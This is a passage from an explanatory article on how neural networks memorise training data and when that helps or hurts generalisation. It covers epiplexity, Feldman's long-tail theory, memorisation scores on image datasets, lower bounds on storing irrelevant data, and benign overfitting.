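Rule 30 comes closer to a real pseudorandom generator when part of the initial row is hidden. Finzi and colleagues removed up to five of 32 cells from the input and ran the rule for four steps. The loss fell to one bit per hidden cell, the lowest possible value, but the computing power needed to reach it grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. The networks behaved as if they were trying every possible completion. Five hidden cells have only 32 completions, but a 128-bit key has far too many possible values to try.

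### Does higher epiplexity improve transfer?

Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity mainly as a guide to choosing training data. They hypothesize that a network which has to learn more structure will have more to reuse on tasks unlike those it trained on. They tested this with chess games, writing either the moves followed by the final position or the final position followed by the moves. Putting the position first makes the data harder to learn, because the moves are hard to infer from the position while the position is easy to work out from the moves. This harder order had the higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, networks that had learned from it did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

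They also estimated that text has more epiplexity than chess games or images, which fits the common observation that training on text transfers most widely. More than 99% of the information in their image dataset was random detail. They compared only a few datasets, which also differ in many other ways.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) call the hypothesis "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, although two of them helped to introduce epiplexity. They trained a separate language model on each of five kinds of text, including Wikipedia and computer code, and compared each model's estimated epiplexity with its average score on seven other tasks. The correlation was 0.88, but with only five data points, its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.99.

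Su and colleagues then used epiplexity to choose training data as a model learned. They used a proxy based on the current loss; *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither estimator naturally provides a signal for each batch that takes little compute. For models with 1.3 billion weights, average accuracy on ten tasks was 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best existing selection method and 42.2% without selection. For models with 124 million weights, the advantage over the existing method was only 0.1 percentage points.

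Their experiment with artificial text gives less support. They rewarded a generator for producing text with high epiplexity, trained a second model on its output, and tested that model on a standard set of language tasks. Its average score rose from 73.9 to 76.7. But it also rose to 76.0 with text from a copy of the generator that had not been trained with these rewards, and to 75.9 with highly repetitive text from a generator rewarded for being predictable. Most of the gain therefore did not come from rewarding epiplexity.

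Even if the correlation holds up, high epiplexity does not guarantee transfer, as Finzi and colleagues emphasise, because the structure a network learns may be irrelevant to the new task.

### Measuring a particular network

Epiplexity is a property of a data source and a computing budget. If one network memorises its training set and another learns the rule behind the same data, the epiplexity is the same for both, just as K(D) is.

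Requential coding gives a length for a particular student, but that length includes memorised examples. When Qiu and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code kept growing, and the guarantee on test loss was best after about one pass. When they compared random strings, images and text, they made only one pass so that the networks would not memorise random content. If a student memorised all 50,000 of the cipher's labels over many passes, its code would take roughly 50,000 bits or more, and the length alone would not show whether those bits encoded labels or rules.

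The code also never gets shorter during training, because it records every batch, including those whose content the network later forgets. If a network memorises its training data and then groks, the code would still include the bits used for memorising.

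## Data where good accuracy requires memorisation

Storing the cipher's labels does not improve a network's accuracy on new images, but in many real datasets a stored example helps to predict later examples of the same kind. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models such data as a mixture of many subpopulations, for example different species of bird photographed from different angles. The data are long-tailed if the rare subpopulations are each tiny but together make up a substantial share of the data.

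A training set of n examples then contains exactly one example from each of many subpopulations. If one of these subpopulations has a frequency of 1/n, there is about a 63% chance that it will appear again in the next n examples, and a learner that has stored the label can predict it when it does. If the frequency is far below 1/n, the stored label will almost never be useful. The learner has seen one example in either case and cannot distinguish the two kinds of subpopulation, so it has to store both labels to predict as well as possible.

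### One label, 3.3 bits

Suppose 50,000 training photographs in ten classes include one of a kakapo, a flightless parrot, and nothing else in the set suggests that it is a bird. A network trained without this photograph gives each class a probability of one tenth, so the photograph's label takes 3.3 bits to encode. Training on the photograph reduces this to almost zero, so the network has stored 3.3 bits. If one new photograph in 50,000 shows a kakapo and the network recognises it, the stored bits save an average total of 3.3 bits across the next 50,000 labels.

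Feldman measures how far a network has memorised the label of example i by

mem(i) = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i).

For the kakapo this is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the network has memorised the label. It has not memorised the label by the definition used here, because the process that generates the data labels every kakapo a bird. Unintended memorisation is zero if the reference model has learned that kakapos are birds and 3.3 bits if it hasn't, while the excess description length (EDL) counts the bits as useful. If the photograph had been blurred and unlike anything in future data, the network would have stored the same number of bits for no benefit.

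### The cost of leaving rare examples out

Feldman's theorem compares a learner with the best possible learner that has the same training data. In the simplest version, each subpopulation is a single item that can recur, and

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen items the learner gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of items that appear once in the training set. An item of frequency α appears exactly once with a probability proportional to α(1−α)^(n−1), so

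τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1−α)^(n−1)],

where E is the average over the possible frequencies. Each item that a learner gets wrong adds the item's frequency to the error. The labels contain no information about the frequencies, so a once-seen item adds τ₁ on average.

Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 items whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples then appear only once, and τ₁ is 0.47/n. With ten classes, a learner that guesses the labels of these items has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15%.

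Not memorising barely reduces accuracy if no items have frequencies near 1/n, even if many are much rarer. It also reduces accuracy less if the learner can partly guess the labels from other data, as a real network might from the kakapo's beak. Even when labels are noisy, it is best to store a label seen only once if it is more likely to be right than any other. But if a subpopulation has many correctly labelled examples, storing a wrong label for another example is unnecessary and can reduce accuracy.

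### Measuring which images networks memorise

Computing mem(i) directly would take millions of training runs, because the network would have to be retrained without each image in turn. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained networks on random subsets containing 70% of the data, using 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100. For each image, they compared how often the networks trained with it and those trained without it classified it correctly.

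About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by 2.6. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. The highest-scoring images were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Feldman and Zhang tested the long-tail argument more directly by searching for pairs of images, one a memorised training image and the other a test image of the same class. They counted a pair if training on the first image raised accuracy on the second by at least 15 percentage points.

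| Dataset | Pairs | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

Removing the training images in these pairs from CIFAR-100 lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. This is good evidence that memorising particular training images helps a network classify particular new ones. However, the pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, so part of the benefit comes from how people collected the data. More than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of these showed similar objects in unrelated photographs.

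Most memorised images had no detectable effect on any test image. The ImageNet pairs involve at most 1,641 training images, less than half a per cent of those memorised. One reason is that the ImageNet test set is about 25 times smaller than the training set, so it lacks examples of most subpopulations that appear once in training. Other images may be mislabelled or too rare to matter, and *SoK* (2023) notes that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones cannot be told apart statistically during training.

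Memorisation can also help image networks pretrained without labels. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) reports that removing the most memorised images from the pretraining data harmed later classification and depth estimation more than removing random images did.

### Storing details that turn out to be irrelevant

To recognise a kakapo after training on a single photograph of another, a network must store something about the first bird's appearance as well as its label. One photograph isn't enough to determine which details are typical of the species and which are particular to that picture. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, constructed two tasks in which every nearly optimal learner must store much of both kinds of detail.

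In the first task, cluster labelling, each cluster fixes the values of a few random positions in a string of d bits, and coin flips fill in the rest. The learner must name the cluster a new string comes from. Suppose strings have 10,000 bits and each cluster fixes 350 of them. Two strings from the same cluster then agree in about 5,175 places, and two from different clusters agree in about 5,000, give or take 50. A learner that has stored one whole string from each cluster can therefore usually label new strings correctly. With 1,000 clusters, someone who knew the fixed positions would need to store only 17 of them and their values for each cluster, which takes about 240 bits per cluster instead of 10,000.

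In the second task, next-symbol prediction, each subpopulation has a random reference string of d bits. Each example consists of the subpopulation's name and the beginning of its string, which is cut off at a random point and has some bits flipped by noise. The learner must predict the next bit.

Let X be a sample of n examples, M the trained model and P the true distribution, including the fixed positions or reference strings. For both tasks, any learner whose error is within a small constant of the optimum satisfies

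I(X; M | P) ≥ c × n × d

for some constant c > 0. Conditioning on P removes everything that the source implies about the examples. Unlike the kakapo's label, the remaining information is therefore memorised by the definition used here too.

The proof concerns subpopulations that appear exactly once in the sample. If there are as many equally common subpopulations as examples, about 37% of the examples come from such subpopulations. For next-symbol prediction, suppose Alice holds one of these examples and sends Bob a message, which stands for the trained model. Bob receives a new beginning of the same reference string and has to predict the next bit. If Alice's string is long enough to include that position, his best prediction is the bit she has there. She doesn't know which position Bob will need, so her message must work for all of them. Anyone with the message could then recover her string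 bit by bit, using the bits already recovered to predict the next one. The message must therefore contain almost the whole string, including the flipped bits, because Alice cannot tell which those are.

For example, suppose a source has 10,000 subpopulations, each with a reference string of 1,000 bits, and a learner sees 10,000 examples in which noise flips a tenth of the bits. Under Brown and colleagues' bound, an optimal learner stores at least 815 kilobits about its sample beyond what the source implies. For a learner whose error is one percentage point above the optimum, the bound falls to about 40 kilobits, so at this scale it is weak for learners that are good but not optimal.

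For cluster labelling, their proof method cannot show that a learner must store more than 72% of the bits in the once-seen examples, though they conjecture that it must store nearly all of them. In experiments with this task, an attacker who could only query the trained classifiers recovered over 97% of those bits on average. The Occam bound guarantees nothing about classifiers that store this much, because they are too complex. On these tasks, no learner can use the sample to find a short description that predicts nearly optimally.

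More data reduces the need to memorise. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) extends the theorem to clusters with n examples each, in the simpler task of telling members of a cluster from background data. For clusters shaped like Gaussian clouds, the necessary memorisation is proportional to d/n, and simple algorithms come close to this limit. For clusters with fixed positions, it falls roughly as d/4^n, because a few examples reveal most of the positions that vary. With d = 10,000 and five examples, these formulas give 2,000 bits and about 10 bits, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The same network could therefore need to store one class in detail and another hardly at all.

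### Fitting noise without much harm

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. The blog post *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains that ordinary overfitting distorts what a model has learned across all inputs, whereas benign overfitting distorts it only near the memorised examples.

A linear model can memorise mislabelled examples with little effect on its outputs for new inputs. Suppose each input has a few informative numbers and a million random ones, which differ from example to example. To change the output on one mislabelled example by an amount c, training can add a multiple of that example's random numbers to the weights. A new input has unrelated random numbers, so its output changes by only about c/1,000. With 2,500 such corrections, the changes mostly cancel out and typically total about 0.05c.

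The stored information can still be large. Suppose that 5% of the labels on 50,000 images in ten classes are random. Someone who knows all the correct labels needs 0.41 bits per image, or 20 kilobits in total, to reconstruct the noisy labels. By the counting bound, a network that fits every label almost certainly holds that much information about the noise, even if its test error is hardly higher than with clean labels.

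Feldman points out that in the settings where theorists have proved overfitting harmless, other methods do equally well without fitting the noise, so these results don't explain why the best classifiers fit their training data perfectly. *ResMem* (2023) also distinguishes memorisation that is compatible with generalisation from memorisation that is necessary for it. It cites a linear-regression problem in which the best predictor's training error is below the noise level.

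### When memorising hurts

The long-tail argument applies only where rare subpopulations matter for accuracy. Feldman and Zhang found very few influential pairs in MNIST, which has little variety and many examples of each digit. According to the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far the theorems apply to typical datasets, and memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

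Memorising can also hide a failure to learn the right rule. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cows that usually stand on grass and camels that usually stand on sand. A network first learns to use the background, because it is easier. If it could not memorise individual images, it would then have to learn the animals' shapes to classify the few cows on sand. A network that can memorise these exceptions does so instead, and once its training loss reaches zero, training no longer pushes it to learn anything else. The paper proves this for a linear model.

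On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 95.6% but only 47.2% on the worst-performing group. A method that gives more weight to examples a network gets wrong when it hasn't trained on them raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% and lowered the average to 92.4%. Earlier methods had already reached 77% to 88% on the worst group without measuring memorisation, so the improvement is only weak evidence that memorisation caused the low worst-group accuracy.

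Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) measured the harm from memorisation in bits in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with two million grammatical strings, all equally likely. A model that knows only the grammar needs 20.9 bits per string, so a shorter code for a training string must come from memorising it. Early in training, the code lengths of training strings and unseen strings fell together towards this value. They stayed there in the smallest model, but in the two larger models they later fell further for training strings and rose for unseen strings.

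Memorisation inevitably increases the loss on unseen strings, because probability given to training strings is no longer available for the others. But moving half of the total probability to the training strings would add only about one bit to the loss on each unseen string, so the increase is large only if a model puts nearly all its probability on the training strings. Memorisation also can't improve predictions in this language, since the grammar already predicts every string as well as possible.

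By contrast, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, found that memorisation helps when the memorised items appear in new combinations. Their networks had to add up the labels of three images. Ten of the images, handwritten characters with labels from 0 to 9, appeared only once each in training, and every test input contained two of them. Networks that processed each image separately had test losses of 0.14 to 0.18 without weight decay, and 0.64 to 2.87 with weight decay strong enough to prevent memorisation. A network that mixed the three images from the first layer had a loss of about 23 either way. The test used exactly the same characters as the training set, so it measured reuse of stored items rather than recognition of new members of a rare group.

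### Three networks that store 20 kilobits

The table compares three hypothetical networks that classify images into ten classes. Each stores roughly 20 kilobits of information about individual labels, in addition to any general rules it has learned.

| Training data | What the 20 kilobits describe | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 6,100 images with random labels | All the labels | None, since accuracy stays at chance |
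| 50,000 images, 5% with random labels | The noise in the labels | Little or no harm if the overfitting is benign |
| 50,000 images, including 6,100 from rare groups seen once | The labels of the rare groups | Better accuracy on new members of these groups |

The number of stored bits is the same in all three cases, so it cannot show whether the bits help. Sorting them by their location in the network would also be difficult. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models that had memorised wrong answers to some two-step reasoning questions. Erasing the intermediate result that the models used to reach correct answers also substantially impaired their recall of the memorised wrong answers, though it impaired correct reasoning on new questions more.

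Stored bits can also help a model generalise later. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), language models first memorised facts with an arbitrary token in place of the relation between two things. Further training then gave the token a meaning, and the models could generalise from the memorised associations. A count taken after the first stage would have recorded those associations only as memorised examples.
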